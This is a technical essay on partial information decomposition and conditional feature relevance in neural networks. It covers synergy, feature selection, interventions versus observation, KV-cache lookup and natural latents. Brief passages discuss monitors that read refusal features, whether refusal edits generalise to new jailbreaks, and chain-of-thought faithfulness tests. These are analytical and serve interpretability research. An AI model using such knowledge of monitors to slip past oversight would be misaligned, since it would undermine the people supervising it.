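The gap is a conditional mutual information, so its size is the same under every PID measure, although whether all of it counts as synergy depends on the measure. Under Bertschinger's definition, all of it does. We prove this below from known properties, but it is not a published theorem.

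One property is that a source's unique information depends only on the two pair tables, which link X (or T) to Y and C to Y. The other is that processing a source cannot increase its unique information, even if the processing adds random noise. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) states this for deterministic functions, and *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) proves the general version. *Unique Information and Secret Key Decompositions* (2019) lists it among the properties that unique information shares with a quantity from cryptography, the rate at which two people can agree on a key that an eavesdropper doesn't learn. The second property follows from the data processing inequality, because unique information is the smallest conditional relevance over a set of joint distributions, and for each of those distributions a processed source has no more conditional relevance than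 the original.

With these two properties, the proof takes four steps.

1. T is a function of X, so T has no more unique information than X has.
2. T is marginally sufficient, so for someone who has T, learning Y does not change the probabilities of the possible values of X. Someone with only T can therefore draw a substitute, X′, at random from those probabilities without seeing Y. Since X′ results from processing T, it has no more unique information than T has.
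3. X′ and X have the same pair table with Y, so they have the same unique information.
4. The unique information of T is therefore at most that of X and at least that of X, which makes the two equal.

X and T also have the same marginal relevance, which is redundant plus unique information. Their redundancy with C is therefore the same, and so is the part unique to C. Only the synergy can differ. Conditional relevance is unique plus synergistic information, so subtracting T's from X's leaves

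I(X;Y|T,C) = synergy of (X, C) − synergy of (T, C).

In the example, the substitute X′ consists of A and a fresh coin toss in place of B. Someone who compared X′ with the replies but didn't see the questions could not detect the swap. Given the questions, however, B predicts every answer and the coin toss predicts none. Marginal sufficiency is a condition on X and Y alone, so replacing B with the coin toss does not affect whether it holds.

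Much of the argument carries over to other measures. *On extractable shared information* (2017) notes that in most decompositions proposed by then, the shared and unique parts depend only on the pair tables. Williams and Beer's original measure gives X and T the same redundancy with C, because each value of X gives the same probabilities for Y as the value of T it maps to. The minimum-mutual-information rule also does, because I(X;Y) = I(T;Y). *Partial information decomposition* also discusses Blackwell redundancy, the most information about Y that a variable can carry if processing either source alone could reproduce its relation to Y. Any relation that can be reproduced from X can also be reproduced from T, by drawing the substitute first, so this redundancy is unchanged too. With any of these measures, subtraction again assigns the entire gap to synergy.

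The shared-exclusion measure is an exception, because its redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other. With C = K, it gives these values in bits:

| Source paired with K | Redundant | Unique to that source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = A | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| X = (A, B) | −0.322 | 1.322 | 0.678 |

The missing bit now splits into 0.737 bits of unique information and 0.263 bits of synergy. An analyst using this measure would find the same gap and describe most of it as information that X carries by itself, even though B is useless for predicting the reply without K.

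### The same objection in a debate about abstraction

The same problem came up in an online forum discussion about causal models. The opening post is about simplifying a causal model by replacing a variable X with a function f(X) that keeps whatever matters elsewhere in the model. In a digital circuit, for example, only whether a wire's voltage is high or low affects distant parts, so one bit can replace the exact voltage. Under the post's definition, f(X) contains everything in X that is relevant to Y if f(X) and X give the same probabilities for Y.

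A commenter replied that this is correct only for someone who conditions on nothing, and gave an example. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, let Z be a third such bit, and let Y be the XOR of all three. X gives no information about Y, so keeping only X₂, or nothing at all, satisfies the definition. Once Z is known, X determines Y, but X₂ alone still gives no information about it.

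The loss is harder to recover here than in the case with A, B and K, where someone who knew K needed only the discarded bit. Even when Z is known, a feature that reads only the discarded bit X₁, or only X₂, doesn't help, because the answer depends on whether the two bits agree.

The comment corrects the post's general definition, but the post's procedure for causal models has a stricter requirement. f(X) must preserve the joint probabilities of *all* the distant variables. If Y and Z are both distant, f(X) must keep the XOR of X₁ and X₂, which determines whether Y and Z agree, so X₂ alone is no longer a sufficient summary. The procedure does not guarantee this when the context is close to X, and the post says that the simplified model does not support questions about a variable's immediate neighbours.

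### Marginal and conditional importance in feature selection

Researchers in statistics and machine learning encountered both problems much earlier, when choosing which input variables a predictor should use. They call these variables features, though they don't need to be extracted from a network. A marginal importance score measures each variable's importance alone, for example by its correlation with the output or by I(Xᵢ;Y). A conditional score measures its importance given other variables, for example by I(Xᵢ;Y | all the others), the information about Y we lose when we remove only that variable.

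*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) shows that neither kind of score is enough, using an example with five yes-or-no variables. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ the opposite of X₃, which leaves eight equally likely combinations. The output is X₁ xor X₂. On the marginal definition, none of the five is relevant, because knowing any single variable leaves the probability of the output unchanged. This definition therefore misses the synergy between X₁ and X₂. On the definition that conditions on all the others, only X₁ is relevant. X₂ and X₄ are excluded because each can replace the other, as is any variable that has a copy.

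They propose two degrees of relevance instead. A variable is strongly relevant if it changes the probabilities of the output when all the other variables are known. It is weakly relevant if it changes them only when some smaller set of the others is known. In the example, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. In terms of information, a relevant variable has positive conditional relevance in at least one context built from the other variables.

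Ruling out weak relevance requires trying every such context, and with 20 other variables there are over a million. Weak relevance is also common. For example, programmers often encode a colour with four possible values as four yes-or-no inputs, exactly one of which is on. Any three of these inputs determine the fourth, so all four count as irrelevant under the test that conditions on everything else, however much the colour matters.

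Kohavi and John also describe how a search for the smallest sufficient set of variables can fail in a limited sample. The FOCUS algorithm examines every subset and chooses the smallest one that determines the label for all training cases. If the data are medical records that include social security numbers, FOCUS will choose the social security number, which determines each diagnosis in the sample only because no two patients share a number. It is useless for diagnosing new patients. Activation vectors are nearly always distinct too, so testing sufficiency on a finite set of inputs can fail in the same way.

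Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, construct cases with continuous variables, which are closer to activations than single bits are. Three of their data sets have two classes, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Within a class, both variables have a standard deviation of about 1, and only the correlation between them differs from one data set to the next. Each variable by itself has the same distribution in all three and gives about 0.49 bits about the class. The information from the pair is very different:

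| Correlation within a class | Both variables together | Synergy (Bertschinger's definition) |
|---|---|---|
| close to +1 | 0.49 bits | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0.72 bits | 0.24 bits |
| close to −1 | 1.00 bit | 0.51 bits |

The two variables relate to the class in the same way, so neither has unique information, and the redundancy is 0.49 bits in every row. Only the synergy changes, so a method that scores the variables one at a time cannot distinguish the three data sets. Guyon and Elisseeff also conclude that a strong correlation between two variables, positive or negative, does not prove that one of them is superfluous. In the last row, the correlation within each class is close to −1, and together the variables separate the classes perfectly.

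In another of their examples, two classes have different means on one variable and the same mean on a second, and the variables are correlated within each class. The second variable has the same distribution in both classes, so alone it gives no information about the class. But it contains part of the noise in the first variable, and subtracting that noise makes the classes easier to tell apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart and the correlation is 0.9, the best possible error rate falls from 16% with the first variable alone to about 1% with both. Statisticians call the second variable a suppressor. Unlike in XOR, the best classifier is a weighted sum of the two variables with a threshold, so a linear probe can use this synergy if it receives both.

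Guyon and Elisseeff also construct an XOR-like case, with four clusters of points at the corners of a square and the class given by the XOR of the coordinates. Neither variable alone separates the classes, and no linear rule using both does either, although the pair contains nearly complete information about the class.

They still recommend ranking variables one at a time as a first step. This requires only one score per variable and resists overfitting better than a search over combinations. Overfitting matters in one of their main applications, finding genes that distinguish healthy patients from cancer patients, where researchers often have fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 measured genes. With so many possible pairs of genes, some will look synergistic by chance. Ranking genes individually can miss real synergy but produces fewer false discoveries, so it is reasonable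 only when strong synergy is rare.

More recent work tries to report both aspects of a variable instead of one compromise score. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, start from the case of two identical features. Someone choosing inputs for a predictor should keep one and drop the other, while someone explaining the data should give them equal importance, so no single number can serve both purposes. They give each feature three numbers:

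- its mutual information with the output
- its synergy, the largest increase in that information that any set of other features can produce
- its redundancy, the part of the first two that disappears when all the other features are known

The sum of the first two quantities minus the third equals the feature's conditional relevance given all the other features. Suppose the output is the XOR of two features and a third feature is a copy of one of them. The copied feature scores zero on both traditional measures, mutual information with the output and conditional relevance given the other features. The new scheme gives it 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, which correctly describes it as useful in combination with the other XOR input and replaceable by its copy.

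House prices in Northern California are an everyday example. Longitude and latitude each predict price only weakly, but together they give an exact location. Longitude also carries some of the same information as distance to the coast.

Searching every set of other features takes as much computation here as it does for weak relevance, so Westphal and colleagues use a shortcut. They order the other features by how much information each shares with the feature under study, starting with the most, and use a further test to remove redundant ones. They assume that other features never combine synergistically to give information about the feature under study. A representation that contains A, B and A xor B as separate features violates this assumption, because any two of them determine the third but none alone gives any information about another.

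## What fixing the context means inside a network

The conditional relevance I(T;Y|C) is an average over all values of the context. Researchers who study a network more often fix the context at one value, either by keeping only the inputs where it has that value or by overwriting the activations that represent it. The average and these two methods can give three different results for the same feature.

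### One context and the average

Suppose a prompt states whether each of two shops is open and then asks about one of them. Let A be 1 if the first shop is open, and B be 1 if the second is. The context C is 0 if the question is about the first shop and 1 if it is about the second. The correct answer Y then equals A when C is 0 and B when C is 1, so C acts as a selector. All three bits are fair and independent, and the network always answers correctly.

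Someone who knows only A can guess Y correctly three times in four, because Y is A in half of the cases and matches A by chance in half of the rest. This leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the marginal relevance of A is 0.189 bits. For someone who also knows C, A gives 1 bit when C is 0 and nothing when C is 1, so the conditional relevance of A is the average, 0.5 bits. Because C alone gives no information about Y, any measure without negative parts splits the 0.5 bits into 0.189 unique to A and 0.311 of synergy between A and C.

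A noisy feature that gave 0.5 bits in both contexts would have the same average as A, so to tell them apart we need the relevance in each context separately, I(T;Y|C=c). *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) defines a corresponding kind of independence, which requires two variables to be independent given one value of the context rather than every value, as ordinary conditional independence does. The paper represents such dependences as a decision tree. For the selector, the tree tests C first and then either A or B, so it needs four leaves where a full table needs eight rows. A variable is irrelevant in a context if no path that fits the context tests it, as is the case for A when C is 1.

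If the average is zero, the relevance is zero in every context that occurs. If the average is small, the relevance can still be large in a rare context, because a context with probability p can have a relevance of up to 1/p times the average. Suppose only 1% of the questions are about the first shop. The conditional relevance of A is then 0.01 bits and its marginal relevance is below 0.0001 bits, but A determines the answer to all of those questions.

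### Observing a context and setting it

Suppose an early layer writes the same fair bit into two features, A and T, and later layers read only A, so that the output is Y = A. Anyone who observes T can predict the output perfectly, but overwriting T doesn't change the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to criticise a common way of dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs. The method, based on Shapley values, averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The unused copy gets half the credit if we estimate the unknown inputs from the known ones, but none if we set the known inputs and draw the others independently of them.

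Mutual information has a counterpart for setting, called information flow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives its simplest form:

Σ p(t) Σ p(y|do(t)) log₂ [ p(y|do(t)) / Σ p(t′) p(y|do(t′)) ].

Here do(t) means that someone has set T to t, whatever value it would have had. If we replace do(t) with t throughout, the formula becomes I(T;Y). For the two copies it gives these values in bits:

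| Already known or held fixed | A observed | T observed | A set | T set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the other feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and T have the same observed values in both rows, so observation alone cannot show which feature the network uses.

The same problem affects the context. Suppose the network that answers questions about the shops also holds an unused copy of C. If we keep only the inputs where the copy is 0, C is also 0, and A gives 1 bit. If we instead overwrite the copy with 0 on all inputs, C still varies and A gives 0.189 bits.

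Observation can also understate a causal effect. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update from their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule studied, much of the row repeats a regular pattern. A cell's past there predicts its next state almost perfectly, so observing a neighbour adds almost nothing, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. Averaged over the whole row, a cell's left neighbour added 0.080 bits about its next state beyond what its own past provided, but the information flow from that neighbour was 0.523 bits.

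Trained networks show similar gaps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen connection. But other interventions showed that the depth directions help compute where the attention goes.

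In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked sparse-autoencoder latents by how closely they align with the direction of a truthfulness probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of this difference comes from the method, since the second ranking already selects latents that affect the output. The alignment ranking also ignores how active a latent is. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity by choosing 16 latents for their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers.

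Setting a feature, unlike observing it, can produce combinations of values that never occur on real inputs. If we overwrite A and leave T alone, for example, the two copies differ, and we may learn little from the network's response about how it normally operates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over this problem. Janzing and colleagues recommend setting for almost all uses, while researchers working on risk management object that it tests a model on points that never occur in the data.

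### Choosing inputs can create dependence

Keeping only some inputs can also make independent features dependent. Take two independent fair bits, A and B, and keep only the inputs where at least one of them is 1. Among these inputs, B must be 1 whenever A is 0, so A and B share 0.252 bits of information. Nothing in the network connects them, so setting A would leave B unchanged.

Statisticians call a variable that depends on two others a collider, like the previous section's example of a car that won't start. Selecting on a collider creates this kind of dependence. A network's output is usually a collider too, so a researcher who studies only the prompts a model refused, or only the questions it answered correctly, may find relationships between features that exist only in that selection.

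Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what such a filter does to one common test. The test edits a step of a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Let F be 1 if it does, and let R be 1 if the original answer was correct. Testing only the correctly answered questions changes the score by

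P(F=1|R=1) − P(F=1) = Cov(F,R) / P(R=1).

On 1,000 arithmetic problems, the filter raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 percentage points, and it also raised the scores in the other three deployments Pan and Pan tested. A model can reach a correct answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, so selecting correct answers could make the two routes dependent. But Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in these runs, so the result does not demonstrate that mechanism. The gap may also arise because easier problems produce both more correct answers and more appropriate changes. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every response whenever the test allows it.

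### When the whole input is known

Let U be the complete input, with every token included. An ordinary network computes its activations from U without any randomness, so for someone who knows U, the value of T is already certain. This gives

I(T;Y|U) ≤ H(T|U) = 0.

Every feature therefore has zero conditional relevance given the full input, however important it is to the computation. This holds even if the model samples its output from the probabilities it computes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the same point about hidden states. They contain no information that the complete input lacks, so the useful question is how the network organises and uses the information it already has.

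The relevance of A in the selector depends on how much of the input someone already knows:

| Already known | Relevance of A |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.189 bits |
| B | 0.311 bits |
| C | 0.5 bits |
| B and C | 0.5 bits |
| A, B and C | 0 bits |

A claim that a feature is relevant "in context" has no definite meaning until we specify a partial context. That context must be small enough that the inputs still vary once it is fixed. A vector of a thousand activations usually identifies a single input in the data set, so conditioning on it makes every feature look irrelevant.

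In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) choose the partial context explicitly. To study what the layers of a language model add about a word's part of speech, they condition on the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word before any information from neighbouring words is added. They also count only the information that a simple probe can use. They found that part-of-speech information from the surrounding words persists in the later layers of RoBERTa, while the part already available from the word itself fades. An ordinary comparison, without conditioning, suggests that part-of-speech information as a whole fades in those layers.

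The input distribution matters as much as the context. If the two shops in our prompts are always open or closed together, A gives 1 bit whichever shop the question is about, and C is irrelevant. The network still contains the selector, but we cannot detect it from these inputs.

Interventions still work when the whole input is fixed. T then has only one value, so we learn nothing by observing it, but we can overwrite it and see whether the output changes. This is how ablation and patching can find effects on a single prompt.

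### Synergy without interaction

Components interact if their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two bits, we can measure this by setting each to 0 or 1 and computing

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

For the sum A + C this is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, although the sum has 1 bit of synergy. The synergy arises because A alone leaves the value of C uncertain, and knowing C removes that uncertainty. The table gives the synergy under Bertschinger's definition alongside the interaction:

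| Output | Bits A and C in the data | Synergy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + C | independent | 1 bit | 0 |
| A + C, with 5 in place of 2 | independent | 1 bit | 3 |
| A xor C | independent | 1 bit | −2 |
| A and C | independent | 0.5 bits | 1 |
| A and C | always equal | 0 bits | 1 |

The first two rows differ only in the label of one output value, so every information measure is the same for the additive function and the non-additive one. In the last row, the network computes AND, but A and C never differ in the data, so all the information is redundant. The interaction can be detected only by setting one bit without the other.

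Continuous variables behave the same way. *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015) gives an extreme form of the previous section's suppressor, in which A and B are independent Gaussian variables and subtracting B from the sum A + B leaves exactly A. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) finds that this kind of synergy remains if we measure information by the reduction in variance instead of in bits.

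This matters for transformers because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If Y is the sum of three independent Gaussian terms of equal variance, one term gives 0.292 bits about Y alone and 0.5 bits once we know a second, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.208 bits even though the terms don't interact. With 100 equal terms, the excess for any two of them is below 0.0001 bits. So addition alone can produce a lot of synergy between two large contributions, but produces little when both are small.

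Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, separating the rules that govern a system from the statistical patterns it produces. Their example has three two-state units, each of which tends to differ from the other two. Since there are only two states, at least two units must always agree. If the tendency is so strong that all three never agree, the six other arrangements are equally likely. The total dependence among the units is then 0.415 bits, but the dependence within the three pairs adds up to only 0.245 bits, even though the rules involve only pairs.

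Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, reviews many such cases and concludes that synergy does not imply a mechanism that joins three or more elements. Pérez-Reche also warns that the order of an interaction depends on the variables used to describe the system. In a network, therefore, the effects of two components on the log-odds of an answer can add exactly even though the components interact in their effect on its probability.

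### Matching the measure to the claim

Observed relevance is enough if the goal is only to predict the output. A monitor that reads a copy of a refusal feature that the network doesn't use works as well as one that reads the original, as long as the two features stay equal on the inputs the monitor receives. The context to fix is then whatever other information is available to the monitor.

To *change* the output, we need evidence from interventions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored sparse-autoencoder features on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

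In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither approach is right for every purpose. When they explained a loan model's decisions, credit based on setting the inputs was better at showing applicants what would lower their predicted risk. When they looked for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, credit based on observation found more of them, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. Explaining a network's computation is closer to the loan case.

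Interventions still support only limited claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If replacing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that the edit has that effect under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks. To claim that two components interact, we also have to change them separately and together, and state the scale on which we measure the output.

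## What a summary must keep to work in every context

A summary has no gap if the representation X adds nothing for someone who already has the summary T and the context C:

I(X;Y|T,C) = 0.

This average is zero only if the gap is zero in every context that occurs. We call a summary with zero average gap sufficient in every context, and ask how small it can be.

### Merging only what every context treats alike

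Suppose that every pair (x, c) of a representation and a context can occur, and that T merges two values x and x′. Someone who has T and knows the context c cannot tell which of the two is present. If they gave different probabilities for the output in that context, finding out which one it was would add information about Y. T may therefore merge x and x′ only if

p(y|x,c) = p(y|x′,c) for every output y and every context c.

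Merging all the values that pass this test gives the smallest sufficient summary. Any other function of X that is sufficient in every context merges only values within these groups, so it determines which group X is in and has at least as much entropy as this summary.

The rule for marginal sufficiency compares values of X by their output probabilities averaged over contexts, while the new rule compares their output probabilities in each context. In the example of the statement and the question, true and false statements have the same average output probabilities but opposite answers in each context, so the new rule requires a summary to distinguish them.

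If X and C are independent, a summary T of X that is sufficient in every context is also marginally sufficient. Inputs with the same summary give Y the same probabilities in each context, and averaging these over contexts with the same weights gives the same result. If X and C are dependent, this can fail. When X, C and Y are copies of one bit, for example, a constant summary is sufficient for a reader who knows C but useless to one who doesn't. T will serve both readers if it keeps all the information X carries about the pair (Y, C), so that I(X;Y,C|T) = 0. By the chain rule, I(X;Y|T) and I(X;Y|T,C) are then both zero.

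### Looking up one bit in sixteen

Let X be 16 independent fair bits, let C be a position from 1 to 16 chosen at random, and let Y be the bit at that position. For someone who doesn't know the position, the probability that Y is 1 is the number of ones in X divided by 16. The number of ones is therefore marginally sufficient, and its entropy is about 3.05 bits.

A summary that works for every position has to keep all 16 bits, because any two different strings differ in at least one position, and the context may be that position. This is true however rarely a position comes up, as long as it can.

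| Summary | Size | Relevance, position unknown | Relevance, position known |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of ones | 3.05 bits | 0.047 bits | 0.047 bits |
| first three bits | 3 bits | 0.008 bits | 0.188 bits |
| all of X | 16 bits | 0.047 bits | 1 bit |

With the number of ones, we can guess Y correctly about 60% of the time, and learning the position doesn't help. Three of the original bits are a worse summary when the position is unknown but a much better one when it is known. In that case, they are close to the best possible for their size, because the bits of X are independent and a summary with s bits of information about X therefore has a conditional relevance of at most s/16. By the same reasoning, a summary needs at least 8.5 bits to give answers that are right 90% of the time, averaged over positions.

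### Attention as lookup

Attention in a transformer can perform this kind of lookup. For each earlier token, an attention head stores a key vector and a value vector in the key-value cache. The head compares a later token's query vector with all the keys and outputs an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches, so which stored details matter depends on a query that may come thousands of tokens later.

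Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the lookup problem to prove a lower bound on the size of the cache. In this problem, one person holds a string of bits and sends a single message to another, who holds a position and must name the bit there. The message's length must be proportional to the number of bits, even if the second person only has to be right with probability 2/3. Haris and Onak write a table of nd bits into n value vectors of dimension d and give them nearly perpendicular keys. A query that is a large multiple of one key puts almost all the weight on the matching value, so the head returns that row of the table. The first person could send the memory used to compute attention as the message, so any method that reproduces attention, even approximately, must store on the order of nd bits, provided d is at least proportional to log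 n. This bound is for the worst case, and real text has structure that a compressor can exploit.

In practice, hiding the question makes compression considerably harder. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (2026) gives the example of a contract that is compressed before people ask dozens of questions about it. SnapKV, a common method, uses the question to choose which cached tokens to keep. *KVzip* (2025) tested it on several questions about the same passage. SnapKV was accurate when it compressed the passage separately for each question, but much less accurate when later questions reused the cache compressed for the first.

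*VarRate* (2026) reports that SnapKV lost 12.96 and 14.66 points in two comparisons when the question was hidden during compression. The uncompressed cache gained 0.08 and 0.55 points, so the change of prompt does not explain the loss. VarRate's own method, which stores less important tokens coarsely instead of deleting them, lost 3.53 and 5.50 points. A method that estimates future queries lost 21.68 points, so trying to predict the question does not necessarily help.

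KVzip and the more recent *EchoPress* (2026) instead keep what the model needs to reproduce the passage. This is a sensible substitute when the questions are unknown, since reconstructing the passage is enough to answer every question about it.

### Coding for computing

Information theorists studied the same problem as one of communication. A sender sees X but not C. A receiver knows C and has to work out Y = f(X,C) from the sender's message. Alon Orlitsky and James Roche, in *Coding for Computing* (2001), found the shortest possible message per case when the sender encodes many independent cases together and the chance of error goes to zero. If every pair (x, c) can occur, the answer is

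H(T|C),

where T is the smallest summary that is sufficient in every context. No cleverer code can avoid keeping T. The receiver's knowledge of C saves only what C already reveals about T, which is nothing when X and C are independent. In the lookup, the sender must transmit 16 bits for the receiver to learn one, while a sender who knew the position would need a single bit.

A proof in Kuzuoka and Watanabe's *Distributed Computing for Functions with Certain Structures* (2016) explains why the message must contain the whole list of outputs, one for each context. The sender writes the message without knowing C, so the receiver can decode it as if C had any other value.

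The number of bits a summary must keep does not depend on how much synergy there is. Adapting two of Kuzuoka and Watanabe's examples, let X and C be 16 fair bits each. In the first example, Y is the XOR of all 32 bits. X gives no information about Y without C, but a one-bit summary, the XOR of X's own bits, is enough in every context. In the second, we AND each bit of X with the matching bit of C, and Y is the XOR of the 16 results. When C has a single 1, Y equals the bit of X at that position. The 1 can be at any position, so the summary must keep all 16 bits. In both examples, the output is one bit and nearly all of the information is synergy. The size of the summary depends instead on how many independent bits of information about X are needed to cover every context.

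A sender who knows something about the context in advance can leave more out of the summary. *Optimal Zero-Error Coding for Computing under Pairwise Shared Side Information* (2022) analyses a sender who knows a function of C, such as the type of request. The sender then needs different summaries for two values of X only if they give different answers in some context of that type. In the lookup example, eight bits are enough if the sender knows that the position is in the first half.

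### When some pairs never occur

If some pairs (x, c) never occur, a summary can merge more values of X. *Conditional graph entropy as an alternating minimization problem* (Harangi, Niu and Bai, 2022) describes the general rule with a graph whose points are the values of X. A line joins two values if some context can occur with both and gives them different outputs. A summary may merge any group of values with no lines between them.

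Such groups can overlap, as in a card game that Orlitsky and Roche used. Alice and Bob each draw one card from a hat that holds a 0, a 1 and a 2, and the higher card wins. Let X be Alice's card, C Bob's card and Y the winner. A summary of X must distinguish 0 from 2, because they give different winners when Bob has the 1. It may merge 0 and 1, because the only card Bob could hold in both cases is the 2, which beats them. It may instead merge 1 and 2, which both beat Bob's 0. It can't do both, since that would also merge 0 and 2.

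Alice's card thus has two smallest summaries, each with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Two researchers could extract different features from the same representation, and both features could be complete in every context that occurs.

Over many rounds, Alice needs ⅔ of a bit per round to send either summary to Bob, who knows his own card. She can reduce this to the minimum, 0.541 bits, by assigning her 1 to one group or the other at random. Kuzuoka and Watanabe show that she still needs 0.5 bits per round if Bob wants to know only how many rounds he won in total.

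A summary that relies on certain pairs never occurring can fail when an experiment creates them. If someone sets Bob's card without regard to Alice's, both players can hold the same card and tie. The summary must then distinguish all three of Alice's cards, which takes 1.585 bits. Patching can also create such pairs in a network.

### What is relevant far away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar requirement by asking which details a good high-level description can leave out. We first decide which variables count as near X and which count as far away. The summary must then keep everything X says about all the far variables F taken together:

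P(F|T) = P(F|X).

An astronomer predicting the Sun's path, for example, can treat the other stars as points, because the distribution of their mass hardly matters at such distances.

Wentworth points out that relevance can depend on other variables, as when a program tests a condition and returns one of two values. A summary could keep what is relevant in any possible case, or only what is relevant on average. Wentworth averages over the near variables and keeps whatever matters to the far ones. In the lookup, the number of ones is enough if the position is near X. If the position and the output are both far away, F is the pair (C, Y), and the summary must keep all 16 bits. The requirement therefore prevents the failure only for contexts we classify as far. In a network, a neighbouring feature or the next token could easily count as near.

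A stronger, causal version of the requirement must also hold when someone sets any of the far variables to any values. This rules out summaries that rely on missing pairs, like those in the card game.

Wentworth's later work on *natural latents* looks for a variable that captures what several parts of a system have in common. A natural latent has to satisfy two conditions, at least approximately:

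- mediation: once we know the latent, the parts are independent of each other
- redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the latent

If a coin has an unknown bias, that bias is a natural latent for the first 500 and last 500 of 1,000 flips, because the two halves are independent once we know the bias and either half gives a good estimate of it. Three single flips have no natural latent, because one flip reveals too little about the bias.

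Mediation ensures that the latent contains all the information one part provides about the others, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. The latent is therefore the smallest summary to keep if we will need to predict some other part but don't yet know which aspect of it.

XOR has no natural latent. The parts are two independent fair bits, A and C, and their XOR. Any two of these three bits are independent, so a variable that each bit alone determines must be constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves them dependent. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can recover the latent after removing any one part. The pair (A, C) meets this requirement because any two of the bits determine the third, but it describes the whole system without compressing it.

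### Adding synergistic variables

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, argues that everyday concepts cause the same trouble. No single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so "this is a dog" is not redundant across the atoms. We don't need all of the atoms either, because a paw or a strand of DNA is enough. Ruthenis proposes to find such concepts in three steps:

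1. For every set of variables, define a synergistic variable, which gives as much information as possible about the whole set and none about any smaller part of it. For two fair bits this is their XOR.
2. Add the synergistic variables to the pool and treat them like the original ones.
3. For every set in the larger pool, extract what its members share, and remove anything that a more widely shared variable already contains.

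Cryptographers can split a secret into ten shares so that any three are enough to recover it, but no two give any information about it. The secret is the synergistic variable of each group of three, and the third step merges these copies of the secret into one.

The proposal helps when the synergy lies within X. In the forum example, where the output was the XOR of X₁, X₂ and a later bit Z, the pool would contain X₁ xor X₂, which is what a summary of X has to keep. The proposal doesn't help when the synergy is between X and a context that arrives later. In the example of the statement and the question, the synergistic variable is B xor K, which nobody can compute before the question arrives, so the summary has to store B.

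Ruthenis acknowledges that the method counts some information twice. Two fair bits have 2 bits of entropy, but storing them with their XOR takes 3, and the aim was to find the shortest description. PID avoids this because it divides an amount of information without constructing variables. Ruthenis tentatively suggests that a synergistic variable may really describe the probability distribution, in which case the total should exceed 2 bits. The pool of three bits also still contains synergy, since it takes two of them to determine the third.

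The definition in the first step is also strict enough to exclude the example Ruthenis uses to illustrate it. The example is a grid of 10,000 pixels in which eight adjacent pixels are always on, and Ruthenis takes their shape to be synergistic. But because exactly eight are on, any 9,999 of the pixels determine the last one, so a smaller part of the set reveals the shape.

One reader suggested dropping the synergistic variables and looking for redundancy across groups instead. "Dog" would then be redundant across all the groups of atoms that are enough to identify a dog. Ruthenis replied that this definition felt more correct. It still requires searching over groups, and 16 variables can form 65,535 of them.

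### Compression that networks learn

*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether trained networks save space by letting features share a direction if they never matter in the same context. It used small networks that compress 20 independent features into 10 dimensions and then reconstruct them. For half of the inputs, labelled comedy, only errors on the first ten features counted. For the other half, labelled tragedy, only errors on the last ten did. The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, as they did when importance was constant, and features overlapped as readily within each group as between groups.

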